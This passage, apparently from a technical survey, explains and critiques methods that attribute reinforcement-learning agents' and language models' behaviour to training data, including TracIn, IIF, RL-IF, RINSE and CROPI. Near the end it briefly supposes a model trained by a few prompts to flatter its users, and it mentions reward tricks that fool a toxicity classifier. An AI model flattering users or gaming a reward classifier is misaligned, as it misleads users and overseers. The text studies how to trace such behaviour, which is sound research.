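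Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, avoided that cost by choosing a simpler target. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would perform from data gathered under a different one. The simplest estimator weights the total reward of each recorded trajectory (a sequence of states, actions and rewards) by how much likelier the new policy was to produce it, and averages the results. If trajectory $j$ has weighted reward $x_j$ and the average over $N$ trajectories is $\hat v$, removing it changes the estimate by exactly

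$$\frac{\hat v - x_j}{N-1}.$$

They also derived exact formulas for more complex estimators, including one that values a transition by averaging over similar ones. They applied that estimator to intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Six of the 6,863 transitions each changed the estimate by more than 5%, and a specialist reviewed them. One, which changed the estimate by 29%, showed a sudden drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated. The specialist judged it to be a measurement error or a harmless brief dip. Another appeared to have a wrong time stamp. After correction, neither was influential.

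This is a practical way to find bad data, but it explains the estimate, not the policy. Gottesman and colleagues had built the treatment policy from a separate set of patients, so the faulty records did not affect its recommendations.

In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023), Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues removed data from the training of the policy itself. Finding the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes a decision would have been ideal, but it is feasible only in small problems, so they removed groups of similar trajectories instead. They used a sequence model to turn each trajectory into a vector, clustered the vectors, and retrained the agent once without each cluster. They then attributed a decision to the cluster whose removal changed the action most, breaking ties by choosing the cluster whose removal least changed a vector summarising the whole dataset.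 This took 10 extra training runs for a small grid maze with 60 trajectories, 8 for the submarine game Seaquest and 10 for a simulated running robot.

In the maze, the attribution for one decision included trajectories that never came near the square in question. A search limited to neighbouring states, like the one for the driving agent, would miss these trajectories. But they were in a cluster with one that did pass through the square, and removing the whole cluster at once cannot show which trajectories mattered.

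The Seaquest results are harder to interpret. Removing any one of the eight clusters changed the agent's action in 90% to 94% of states, compared with 2% to 14% in the maze. If almost every action changes no matter which cluster is removed, the training is probably unstable, and naming one cluster as the cause means little. The agent's estimated score also rose slightly when either of the two most frequently credited clusters was removed, although Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent matched or beat all the others.

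Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the work. They confirmed the main findings in the maze, but had no code for the other environments and wrote their own. With this code, removing clusters lowered the estimated score in Seaquest and Breakout, as claimed, but not for the running robot or in Q\*Bert, another video game. Their Seaquest agent had an estimated score of 3.6, against 86.0 in the original, so the two studies tested very different agents. They also criticised the restriction to one cluster per decision, which rules out explanations that combine different kinds of experience.

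A long trajectory can contain several behaviours, so Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divided trajectories into shorter segments. They grouped the segments into behaviours, such as refilling oxygen in Seaquest, and trained a model to imitate each one. They then credited an action to the behaviour whose model best predicted it. They never removed data, so a good match shows that the action resembles a behaviour, but not that the agent learned the action from it. The evidence consists mainly of illustrated examples, and they acknowledge that the meaning of some groups is unclear.

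### Switching off what an experience trained

Many agents that gather their own data store it in a replay buffer and train on each experience repeatedly. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed a network that let them remove the influence of stored experiences without retraining. Each experience gets a random mask that switches off about half of the network, and training on that experience changes only the active half. To estimate how the agent would perform without the experience, they flip the mask and run the half that was not trained on it.

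Single experiences had a negligible effect, so each block of 5,000 consecutive experiences shared a mask. For a simulated humanoid, the calculations took about a day, while retraining once for each block, with that block left out, would have taken an estimated 462 days.

The removal is not exact, however. Two random masks agree on about half of their positions, so flipping one also removes much of what the agent learned from other blocks. The removed block can also indirectly affect the half it never trained, because other blocks train that half toward values computed partly by the half the removed block did train. Hiraoka and colleagues' proof that the removed block does not affect the flipped half depends on assuming that this indirect effect is negligible.

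Their accuracy test was also lenient. It checked whether the half trained on an experience did better on that experience than the other half, which was true for over 90% of experiences for the value estimates and over 70% for the policy. This tests the direction of the effect but not its size, and does not compare it with real retraining. In eight other tasks, they inserted 5,000 experiences whose rewards they had reversed and multiplied by 100. The method rated these as strongly influencing value learning in all but one task. But it also rated them as improving the accuracy of the agent's value estimates, so a search for harmful experiences by that measure would have missed them.

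Hiraoka and colleagues also used the masks to repair agents. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, removing the most harmful block raised the average score of the two worst of ten runs from about 1,000 to over 3,000. They found that block by testing the flipped masks in the simulator, which took up to 3 million extra steps. Picking the best of many half-networks would raise the score somewhat even if the masks were unrelated to the experiences, so the improvement is weak evidence that the removed block caused the low scores. The masks must be in place from the start of training, so the method cannot explain an agent already trained without them.

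## Which experiences drove the latest policy update?

Many methods for neural networks start by estimating how much each experience contributed to a single parameter update. One update is a small change, and the effects of small changes are easy to estimate. An ordinary network has no lookup table to replay or masks to flip, and retraining it once per experience takes too much compute.

### From an update to an influence score

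Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $f(\theta)$ the attribution target. Each record $i$ in the batch contributes a push $g_i$, which is the gradient of that record's loss with the sign reversed. In the basic scheme, this is the record's advantage times the gradient of the log-probability of the logged action. The update adds up the pushes and multiplies them by a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_i g_i.$$

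If the step is small, $f$ is almost linear over that distance, so its change is roughly its gradient times the change in the parameters:

$$f(\theta') - f(\theta) \approx \nabla f(\theta) \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = \sum_i \eta\, \nabla f(\theta) \cdot g_i.$$

The change is now a sum of one dot product per record, and each dot product is that record's influence score. The score is positive if the record moved the parameters in a direction that raises the target, and negative if it moved them in a direction that lowers it.

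For example, suppose a policy brakes at a junction with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta_1 + w\theta_2)})$, where $w$ is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one. The parameter $\theta_1$ is a general tendency to brake, and $\theta_2$ is an extra tendency on wet roads. Both start at 0, so the policy brakes half the time. The target is the log-probability of braking on a wet road, whose gradient is (0.5, 0.5). The step size is 0.1.

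| Record | Advantage | Push on $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ | Influence score | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, drove on, left the road | −4 | (+2, +2) | +0.200 | +0.205 |
| Dry, drove on, crossed safely | +1 | (−0.5, 0) | −0.025 | −0.023 |
| Wet, braked, crossed safely | −2 | (−1, −1) | −0.100 | −0.088 |

The last record pushes the policy the wrong way. Braking was a good choice with a true advantage of, say, +1, but the network that predicts future reward had overestimated it, so the record entered the batch with an advantage of −2. The update raises the chance of braking on a wet road from 50% to 53.7%, but without the faulty record it would have reached 58.7%.

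The dry-road record also matters, because both kinds of road share $\theta_1$.

The scores sum to 0.075, and the true change in the log-probability is 0.072. With a step size of 1, the estimate would be 0.75, but the true change would be only 0.49.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for supervised learning as TracIn. The initial idea was to credit a training example with the fall in loss on a test example at every step that used the training example. If each step uses a single training example, these credits add up exactly to the total fall in loss, unlike leave-one-out effects.

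Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's effect among its members. The linear estimate does it automatically. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, with loss $\ell$, parameters $w_t$ at step $t$ and batch size $b$, the score is

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{t:\, z \text{ in batch } t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z).$$

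In practice, developers evaluate the gradients at a few saved checkpoints instead of every step.

For a model that recognizes handwritten digits, the estimated change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. Garima and colleagues also mislabelled 10% of the images in another dataset, then ranked all the images in it by how much each one influenced its own loss. Over 80% of the mislabelled images appeared in the first fifth of the list, compared with less than half for two earlier methods.

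However, the sum over steps is not a leave-one-out effect. If the data contains two copies of an example, TracIn credits both, although deleting either one might change nothing. Garima and colleagues see this as an advantage. The sum also doesn't account for how deleting an example from an early step would change the parameters at every later step.

### One training round at a time

In reinforcement learning, deleting a record would also change later data, because the policy trained on that record collects the data that follows. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring influence only within one training round. In most of their experiments, the agent collects 2,048 records and goes through them ten times in batches of 64, for 320 gradient steps on the same data. TracIn can handle these steps. The updated policy then collects new records by random sampling, which cannot be differentiated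 directly. Hu and colleagues warn that if scores ignored this sampling, their errors could grow exponentially over rounds.

Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the numbers computed from them, including the estimated advantage. To explain a single decision, the target is the log-probability $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ of the chosen action. To explain performance, one would like to use the policy's expected total reward, but estimates of it are noisy, and there is no fixed test set because each policy reaches different situations. Hu and colleagues use a surrogate instead:

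$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi^{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big].$$

It rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely. The reference policy $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of the round, so the round's log can also serve as the test set.

At the start of the round, the gradient of this surrogate is the average of the individual records' gradients. A record's score is then the dot product of its gradient with that average, and a "harmful" record is one whose gradient points against the average. This is sensible as long as following the average gradient improves the policy.

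### What the scores revealed

The most harmful records had wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, many of these records had a positive advantage for a step away from the goal or a negative one for a step towards it. Hu and colleagues checked this by estimating the true advantages from the average outcomes of many attempts. Among the records with the lowest scores, the logged advantage often had the opposite sign to the true one, and the error was large.

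The researchers also tracked how an agent in a highway simulator learned to slow down when close behind another car. Early in training, the records ranked most influential were those where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, almost regardless of the traffic. Later, the top records were those where the agent was close behind another car. As this pattern replaced the first, scores differed less between similar records, by one measure. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and the ranking was mostly noise. The same three phases appeared in Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height.

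The phases may reflect changes in the network more than changes in the experiences. Records affect a decision through shared parameters, so once the network can tell close following from an open road, records from an open road should matter less to decisions about close following. The last phase also suggests that listing the ten records behind the latest update of a nearly converged policy can be misleading, because there will always be a top ten, even if no record in the log made a difference.

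To test this more directly, Hu and colleagues took single rounds, removed the records with negative scores for return, and retrained from the policy at the start of the round. This usually gave a higher return than training on the full log, while removing a similar number of random records usually gave a lower one. Filtering sometimes failed when PPO was doing badly, as in the ninth round of the highway task. This fits the way they calculate the scores, which judge each record against the average push and so are less reliable when that push is bad.

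### Filtering every round

Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) repeats this in every round. The agent collects a log, scores the records, drops some of those with negative scores, trains on the rest and uses the improved policy to collect the next log. To save time, IIF calculates each score only once per round, using the parameters from the start of that round.

It also avoids storing a separate gradient for every record. As Ding, Zhang and colleagues explain in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), a record's gradient in a simple network layer is the outer product of two vectors: the layer's input $a$ and the error signal $\delta$ that training sends back to it. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore

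$$(\delta_i \cdot \delta_j)(a_i \cdot a_j),$$

which requires only the short vectors. In the game and robot tasks, scoring took at most a quarter of a second per round, compared with about two to five seconds for training.

Across these tasks, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same performance. Random filtering did worse than no filtering, so the gain did not come simply from using less data. However, Hu and colleagues reported the best of several filtering strengths for each task, so a new user should expect somewhat smaller savings. Removing every negatively scored record was often a mistake, since records that look harmful individually are not necessarily harmful as a group. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, removing all of them reduced the number of rounds by 9% on average, while removing only the worst eighth reduced it by 28%.

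IIF also sped up training a language model, GPT-Neo 2.7B, to be less toxic. The model continued prompts, and a toxicity detector supplied the reward. The unit of attribution was a prompt with its whole continuation. IIF dropped about half of these in each round, which roughly halved the time per round, and it needed about half as many rounds to converge. It reached a higher final reward than standard PPO in about a quarter of the time. This result required a target that used the advantage only at the end of each continuation. With the original surrogate as the target, IIF improved quickly at first but finished no better than standard PPO.

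### Why better training is only indirect evidence

A filter can improve training without identifying what caused the policy's behaviour. Dropping records that disagree with the average makes the update more consistent, which may help whether or not each score is accurate. Return also depends on thousands of records at once, so many individual scores could be wrong even if the removed records were harmful on average.

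Liu and colleagues provide evidence that filtering records can improve training even when the scores do not accurately predict the effect of removing them. They removed groups of records, retrained over two rounds with fresh data, and compared the measured effects with TracIn's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.06 for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and 0.14 for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, where 1 would be perfect. This comparison is a little unfair to TracIn, because Hu and colleagues designed their scores for one round, not two. Even with such low correlations, IIF needed 14% and 42% less data than standard PPO to reach the same performance on the same two robots.

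The same caution applies to language models that reason step by step. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, scored each answer by comparing its gradient with that of a set of human-preferred solutions. They dropped answers with negative scores and gave more weight to those with high scores. This produced more exact matches than PPO or GRPO for all five models on all three question sets, which covered maths, physics and everyday reasoning. But the human-preferred solutions influence every update, which they don't in ordinary PPO, so the improvement could come from that extra guidance even if the scores were a poor measure of how each answer changed the policy.

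A better test is to insert a cause and check whether the scores identify it. Nautiyal (2026) ran one such test in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* and found that ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without a target, matched or beat the targeted methods in two of three runs.

There is even less evidence for single decisions. Hu and colleagues tested removing records only for the return target, so they did not check whether the top records for slowing down behind another car had caused that behaviour.

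### When learning one problem harms another

The dot product can also show how training on one problem affects a model's answers to others. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, studied this in language models trained on maths problems with automatically checked answers. If the model trains on answer $y$ to problem $x$, the log-probability of answer $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by

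$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x').$$

This is the earlier influence score, with another problem's answer as the target. The dot product measures how similar the two answers' gradients are, and the sign of the advantage $A$ determines whether the update makes the trained answer more or less likely. Rewarding a correct answer can make a correct answer to another problem less likely if their gradients point in opposing directions. Penalising a wrong answer can have the same effect if its gradient is similar to that of the correct answer.

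Calculating these dot products for a large model would have taken too much compute, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the left-hand side instead. They sampled four answers to each of about 40,000 problems before training, then tracked how each update changed the log-probabilities of those answers.

As training went on, each update had a larger effect on answers outside its batch, and the original model's correct answers became less likely. This drop need not be harmful, since the model may have switched to other correct answers, but the test results are stronger evidence of harm. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but after about 300 steps the model solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than before training. On the Minerva benchmark, single-attempt accuracy rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts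 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

In GRPO, a hard problem contributes nothing to the update if every sampled answer to it is wrong. Any change in the probability of its correct answers must then come from training on other problems. Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as "winner-take-all" because problems the model can already solve dominate the updates at the expense of the rest.

The original model sometimes reasoned in code and sometimes in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and the model gradually stopped using code. But code had worked better on the Minerva problems, so the change hurt the model's performance on them.

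As a remedy, they trained only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting the original model's answers. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 71.7% of Minerva problems within 256 attempts, compared with 60.7% after GRPO and 66.9% before training. Because they made both changes at once, the result does not show how much of the harm came from the easy problems. They also did not identify which problems harmed which others, because they measured the effect of whole batches.

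### No clear counterfactual, and the wrong optimiser

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A score estimates how far a record pushed the target during the steps that used it, not what would have happened without the record. A record's long-run effect can have the opposite sign to its score, as Liu and colleagues found for some records in LunarLander. An auditor can take a high score as evidence that a record pushed the latest update towards a behaviour, but not as evidence that the behaviour would be absent without it.

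The derivation also assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which the parameters move in proportion to the sum of the gradients from each experience. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Hu and colleagues used plain SGD for most of the game tasks. They trained the language model with Adam but calculated its scores as if they had used SGD.

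The wet-road example shows how much this can matter. On its first step, Adam moves every parameter by almost the same distance, and the sign of the summed push sets the direction. The pushes in the example sum to (0.5, 1). Without the faulty record, they sum to (1.5, 2), which has the same signs, so Adam would make the same update. The record's leave-one-out effect would be zero, although its SGD-based score is −0.1. The effect is less extreme on later steps because Adam's averages include earlier gradients.

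Ding and colleagues measured the value of the same supervised training examples under both optimisers, using retraining instead of gradients, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared estimated influence with the effect of removing examples from training steps, using a small Llama model fine-tuned with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. With the smallest learning rate, the rank correlation was 0.33 for a method that assumed SGD and 0.67 for one that accounted for AdamW. With a learning rate twelve times as large, the correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.28, so even the method that accounted for AdamW gave poor estimates when the steps were large.

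## How can one experience's effect be followed through later training?

A record can look harmful in its own training round and prove helpful later. Liu and colleagues found two such records in LunarLander. Removing them seemed to improve the policy at first, but after several more rounds the policy was worse without them. The reverse can also happen. Scores that cover one round were also consistently too high for records from late in an episode.

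To account for such later effects, Liu and colleagues' method, RL-IF, estimates a record's influence over several rounds without retraining.

### How a small change carries forward

RL-IF estimates the effect of leaving one use of a record out of a parameter update and then collecting the later data again. It measures this effect on the surrogate for total reward that Hu and colleagues introduced, but uses the policy at the end of the period as the reference instead of the policy at the start.

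Removing a record with push $g_z$ from a batch of $b$ records shifts the parameters by

$$\delta = -\frac{\eta}{b}\,g_z,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. RL-IF follows this shift through every later step. If $\delta_j$ is the shift after step $j$ of a later round, and $\delta_0$ is the shift at the start of that round, then approximately

$$\delta_j = A_j\,\delta_{j-1} + B_j\,\delta_0.$$

The matrix $A_j$ represents later optimisation:

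$$A_j = I - \eta H_j,$$

where $H_j$ is the batch's average Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss curves upwards in some direction, moderate training steps shrink a shift in that direction. If the loss is flat, the shift persists, and if it curves downwards, the shift grows.

The matrix $B_j$ represents later sampling:

$$B_j = \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x g_x\,\nabla\log\pi(a_x\mid s_x)^{\top},$$

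where the sum runs over the records $x$ in the later batch. Multiplying $\nabla\log\pi(a_x\mid s_x)$ by $\delta_0$ gives the change in the log-probability of the logged action. If the shift would have made that action 10% rarer, $B_j$ takes away 10% of the record's push. It uses $\delta_0$ because the policy at the start of the round gathers the whole batch. In the removed record's own round, the data already exists, so this term is zero.

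After the last step, the estimated change in the target is $\nabla f(\theta)\cdot\delta$, where $\theta$ now stands for the final parameters.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a policy has two parameters and the target's gradient is (1, 1) throughout. Removing a record in round 1 shifts the parameters by (0.20, −0.10), which raises the target by 0.10, so the record looks harmful.

Round 2 consists of one step with a step size of 0.1. The loss has a curvature of 8 along the first parameter and is flat along the second, so $A$ multiplies the first component of the shift by $1 - 0.1 \times 8 = 0.2$ and leaves the second unchanged. The shift becomes (0.04, −0.10), and removing the record now lowers the target by 0.06. Later training mostly corrected the first parameter, which the record had pushed the wrong way, but did not undo the record's helpful push on the second.

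The policy would also have gathered different data. Suppose one action in the round-2 batch has a log-probability gradient of (0, 1), and its record contributes a push of (0, 3) to the batch average. Without the round-1 record, the log-probability of that action would have been lower by 0.10, which makes the action about 10% rarer. The term with $B$ therefore subtracts 10% of the record's contribution to the step, or $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 3 = 0.03$, from the second component. (The example ignores the other records in the batch.)

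| Point in training | Shift without the record | Change in target without the record |
|---|---|---|
| End of round 1 | (0.20, −0.10) | +0.10 |
| End of round 2, data as recorded | (0.04, −0.10) | −0.06 |
| End of round 2, data gathered afresh | (0.04, −0.13) | −0.09 |

### Avoiding the large matrices

For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. RL-IF avoids computing the full matrix because it uses only the Hessian's product with a vector $v$. That product is the gradient of $\nabla L \cdot v$, where $L$ is the batch loss and $v$ is held constant. Computing it takes a few times as much work as an ordinary gradient. Multiplying by $B$ takes only dot products and sums of vectors.

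Following each record's shift forward separately would still take too long. RL-IF instead starts with the target's gradient at the end of training and works backwards, multiplying it by the transposed matrices one step at a time. At each step, it scores each record used there by taking the dot product of the current vector and the record's shift. One backward pass scores every record, but it requires the parameters and the batch from every step.

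### How well the scores predict retraining

Removing one record usually changes the policy less than the randomness of training does, so Liu and colleagues removed groups of records in the two-round robot experiment where TracIn had such low correlations. They drew 100 random groups of 4,096 samples, added up the influence scores in each group, and averaged the effect of removing that group over 32 retraining runs. The linear data modelling score is the rank correlation between the summed scores and the measured effects.

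For FrozenLake, they tested single deletions instead and used an ordinary correlation.

| Method | Ant, groups | HalfCheetah, groups | FrozenLake, single deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-IF, both terms | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| RL-IF, optimisation term only | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 | not tested |

RL-IF did better than TracIn on both robots, but these correlations are low. If the data were roughly normal, a rank correlation of 0.2 would mean that the higher-scoring of two random groups is the more influential one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

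Noise in the measured effects lowers the correlation for any method, so the estimates may be only partly responsible. The optimiser may also matter, because RL-IF assumes plain SGD. Liu and colleagues used SGD in FrozenLake but trained both robots with Adam.

Prediction is much easier if the later data stays as recorded. In that setting, RL-IF's estimates correlated strongly with the results of retraining, and the correlation fell only slowly as the period grew from one round to five. TracIn did well over one round but not over longer periods. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* also reports a strong correlation with retraining on fixed data. However, these methods estimate the replay counterfactual, not what a new run would produce.

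### Can later sampling be ignored?

Liu and colleagues argue that the optimisation term is often enough. They prove a bound on how much the sampling term can add over $H$ later rounds:

$$\big(e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha} - 1\big)\prod_t \lVert A_t\rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}.$$

Here $A_t$ combines the optimisation matrices of round $t$. $G$ bounds the size of any record's gradient, $\Lambda$ bounds the curvature, and $L$ bounds how sharply the probabilities of the later data respond to the parameters. $\eta_0$ is the learning rate in the first later round multiplied by the number of steps in a round. When $\alpha$ is small, the first factor is about $\alpha(1+\ln H)$, which grows slowly with $H$.

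The assumptions are restrictive. The learning rate has to fall to a half, a third, a quarter and so on in successive rounds, counting from the round of the removed record, so no single schedule works for records from different rounds. With a constant learning rate, the more general version of the bound can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

The proof also requires $\eta_0\Lambda$ to be below 1. For the Ant robot, Liu and colleagues measured a curvature of about 2,400 and used a learning rate of 0.0001. Each round makes 20 passes over the data, which means at least 20 steps, so $\eta_0\Lambda$ is at least $2{,}400 \times 0.0001 \times 20 = 4.8$. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Ant, one of the two robots in the experiment that supports it.

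Even where the theorem applies, it compares the sampling term with the most that later optimisation could magnify *any* shift. Optimisation may instead shrink a particular record's shift almost to nothing, as it did with the first parameter in the worked example. The sampling term could then be the larger part of that record's effect.

The robot experiments are also an easy test for leaving out the sampling term, because they have only two rounds. Records from the second round have no sampling effect, and records from the first can influence only one new batch. RL-IF's sampling term is also an approximation, because it accounts for different actions in the recorded states but not for the different states those actions would lead to. The matching scores for the two versions show that the estimated term hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out an important effect from the real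 change in later data, especially since both versions predicted so little.

In FrozenLake, dropping the sampling term lowered the correlation from 0.69 to 0.46. TracIn's correlation was 0.54, but the standard errors on these last two figures are about 0.16, so their order is uncertain. The learning rate in FrozenLake was 50 times as high as for the robots, and the measured curvature was much lower, which lets shifts persist longer.

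These results fit Rege's theory, in which the gap between replay and intervention shrinks faster than the effects themselves as the steps get smaller. They are also consistent with his proof that the interventional effect cannot be determined from replays alone. RL-IF can estimate the sampling term because it uses the policy's known action probabilities, and it assumes that the policy affects its data only through its actions.

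### Filtering over several rounds

Liu and colleagues used the optimisation-only scores in a filtering method called RINSE. The agent trains normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if its average return falls. RINSE scores all the records from these rounds and drops some of those with negative scores, usually the worst 10%. It then restores the policy from before these rounds and retrains it on the remaining records, without gathering new ones.

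| Task | Peak reward, PPO | Peak reward, IIF | Peak reward, RINSE | Data RINSE needed to match PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 734 | 862 | 1,643 | 75% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,317 | 1,438 | 1,470 | 45% |
| LunarLander | 99 | 195 | 195 | 50% |
| BipedalWalker | 48 | 111 | 146 | 47% |
| Hopper | 365 | 404 | 431 | 64% |
| FrozenLake | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 54% |

Liu and colleagues report that RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average than standard PPO (the figures in the table average 44%). It saved less time, because scoring and retraining added 62% to 128% to the time per round. RINSE reached PPO's performance 10% to 36% sooner on four tasks, but took slightly longer on Ant and 16% longer on FrozenLake. Each result comes from three runs, and peak performance on Ant varied widely between runs.

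The stopping rule was also important. With a fixed window, training on Ant and BipedalWalker was slow and erratic. RINSE had its largest leads over IIF in peak reward on these two tasks, so those leads are weaker evidence that the scores are accurate than they appear to be in the table.

RINSE also helped make GPT-Neo 2.7B less toxic, a task Hu and colleagues had used for IIF. It reduced toxicity on test prompts more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. At the same level of toxicity, the model trained with RINSE wrote slightly more fluent and varied text than the standard model. Liu and colleagues measured toxicity with a different classifier from the one used in training, so that tricks that worked only on the training classifier wouldn't count as improvement. But the second classifier comes from a toolkit for Danish, and the test prompts were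 in English, so the exact speed-up is hard to trust.

### Scoring prompts without new answers

When a language model trains on questions with checkable answers, a developer can choose the prompts but not the answers the model will write, so the prompt is a natural unit for attribution. A training prompt's influence on a test question is roughly the dot product of the policy gradients for the two, each averaged over the answers the model might give.

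Estimating those gradients normally takes new answers to every prompt, and writing answers is slow. In one comparison, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, found that generating a batch of answers took 320 seconds, while computing the gradients took 36. Their method, CROPI, has the original model answer every prompt several times before training and reuses those answers throughout. For a prompt with $K$ recorded answers, the estimated gradient is

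$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k}\nabla_\theta\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t})}{\pi_0(x_{k,t}\mid s_{k,t})}\right]\hat A_k.$$

Here $x_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $k$ (a token is a word or part of one), $s_{k,t}$ is the text before it, and $T_k$ is the answer's length. The original model is $\pi_0$, the current one is $\pi_\theta$, and $\hat A_k$ is the answer's advantage over the others in its group. The ratio corrects for the change in each token's probability. Correcting each token separately avoids multiplying ratios over a long answer, but it assumes the two models still write similar text.

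The gradients are too large to store for thousands of prompts, so CROPI compresses them. It picks a random subset of a gradient's entries, discards the rest, and multiplies the subset by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. Such projections should roughly preserve the angles between gradients. To test this, Zhu and colleagues checked whether each gradient kept the same closest matches among 50. Projecting the full gradient preserved only about 13% of the closest matches, little better than chance. Projecting a random tenth of the entries preserved nearly 80%. They suspect that rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic build up when all the entries are included.

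CROPI then ranks prompts by the cosine similarity between each prompt's compressed gradient and that of a small validation set. This removes the effect of gradient magnitude, which depends partly on the length of the answers. The score therefore estimates the direction of a prompt's influence but not its size, so a prompt that barely changes the policy can rank first.

### What CROPI gained

Every 100 or 200 steps, CROPI scores the prompts again with the current model and trains on the top 10%. With CROPI, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needed 2.66 times fewer steps than when trained on all 47,000 prompts, and it reached 70% accuracy on the target benchmarks 2.17 times as fast in wall-clock time. The gain looks smaller when accuracy is compared after 24 hours, at 69.9% for CROPI and 69.3% for standard GRPO.

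The published time breakdown covers scoring and training but not generating the initial answers. With eight answers per prompt, as in training, answering all 47,000 prompts would take about as much generation as 370 training steps. Developers who already have such answers can skip this step.

The choice of prompts affected accuracy. After 1,000 steps, training on a random 10% of prompts in each phase gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for the full set and 70.3% for CROPI. Scoring the prompts only once, with the original model, gave 68.7%. This suggests that a prompt's influence changes as the model learns, although the differences are small.

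After 200 steps, Zhu and colleagues compared the gradient estimates for 50 problems with gradients from newly written answers. In 40 cases the cosine similarity was above 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. But the two methods agreed on only 28.8% of the closest matches to each gradient. The estimates are good enough to improve the average quality of thousands of selected prompts, but not to identify the few prompts most responsible for a change.

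Many prompts also get no score because the original model answered them correctly either every time or never, which makes all their recorded advantages zero. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this left about 19,000 of the 47,000 prompts to score. CROPI would not detect the effect of a hard problem that the model learned to solve halfway through training, even if that effect was large.

### One score for the whole run, or a new one at each step?

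In *Understanding Data Influence in Reinforcement Finetuning*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) aimed to estimate how removing a training example would change the final reward. They traced the example's effect back through training and simplified the result by assuming that neighbouring steps are similar. The simplified estimate measures how well the example's gradient aligns with the average gradient of all the training examples. Using this measure to select data raised the reward and sped up training.

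*Dynamic Important Example Mining for Reinforcement Finetuning*, by Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), has the same lead author but drops the assumption that an example's value is fixed. Before each update, the method scores every example by comparing its gradient with the sum of the gradients in the current batch, and gives more weight to examples whose gradients agree with that sum. This improved results on benchmarks that combine images and text by about 1% to 6% and increased training time by 1.2%. The paper gives a bound on the error of these scores that shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. But the scores shrink in the same proportion, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the error is small relative to the score.

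Comparing an example's gradient with the average gradient suits a developer who wants higher rewards overall, but it is less suitable for tracing an unusual behaviour. If a handful of prompts taught a model to flatter its users, their gradients might have little in common with those of thousands of maths problems, and the prompts would then rank low. An investigator would need to replace the average with the gradient of a measure of flattery.

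A prompt's influence also depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning began. *Behavior Injection* (2025) estimated how training on one prompt's answers affects performance on other prompts, using models that had been fine-tuned in different ways beforehand. The fine-tuning that most increased this influence also led to the fastest learning.

Shu and colleagues scored answers to maths problems by whether training on them would make human-preferred solutions more likely. They had GPT-4o label the reasoning in correct answers, and its labels matched human ones in 93 of 100 checked cases. Flawed or missing steps were more common in correct answers with negative scores than in those with positive scores, so the scores can separate answers that earned the same reward. But because the scores depend on the human-preferred solutions, they may partly reflect a similar writing style.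 A separate analysis found that answers with positive scores tended to spell out their arithmetic step by step.

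## Which human judgements changed a language model's behaviour?

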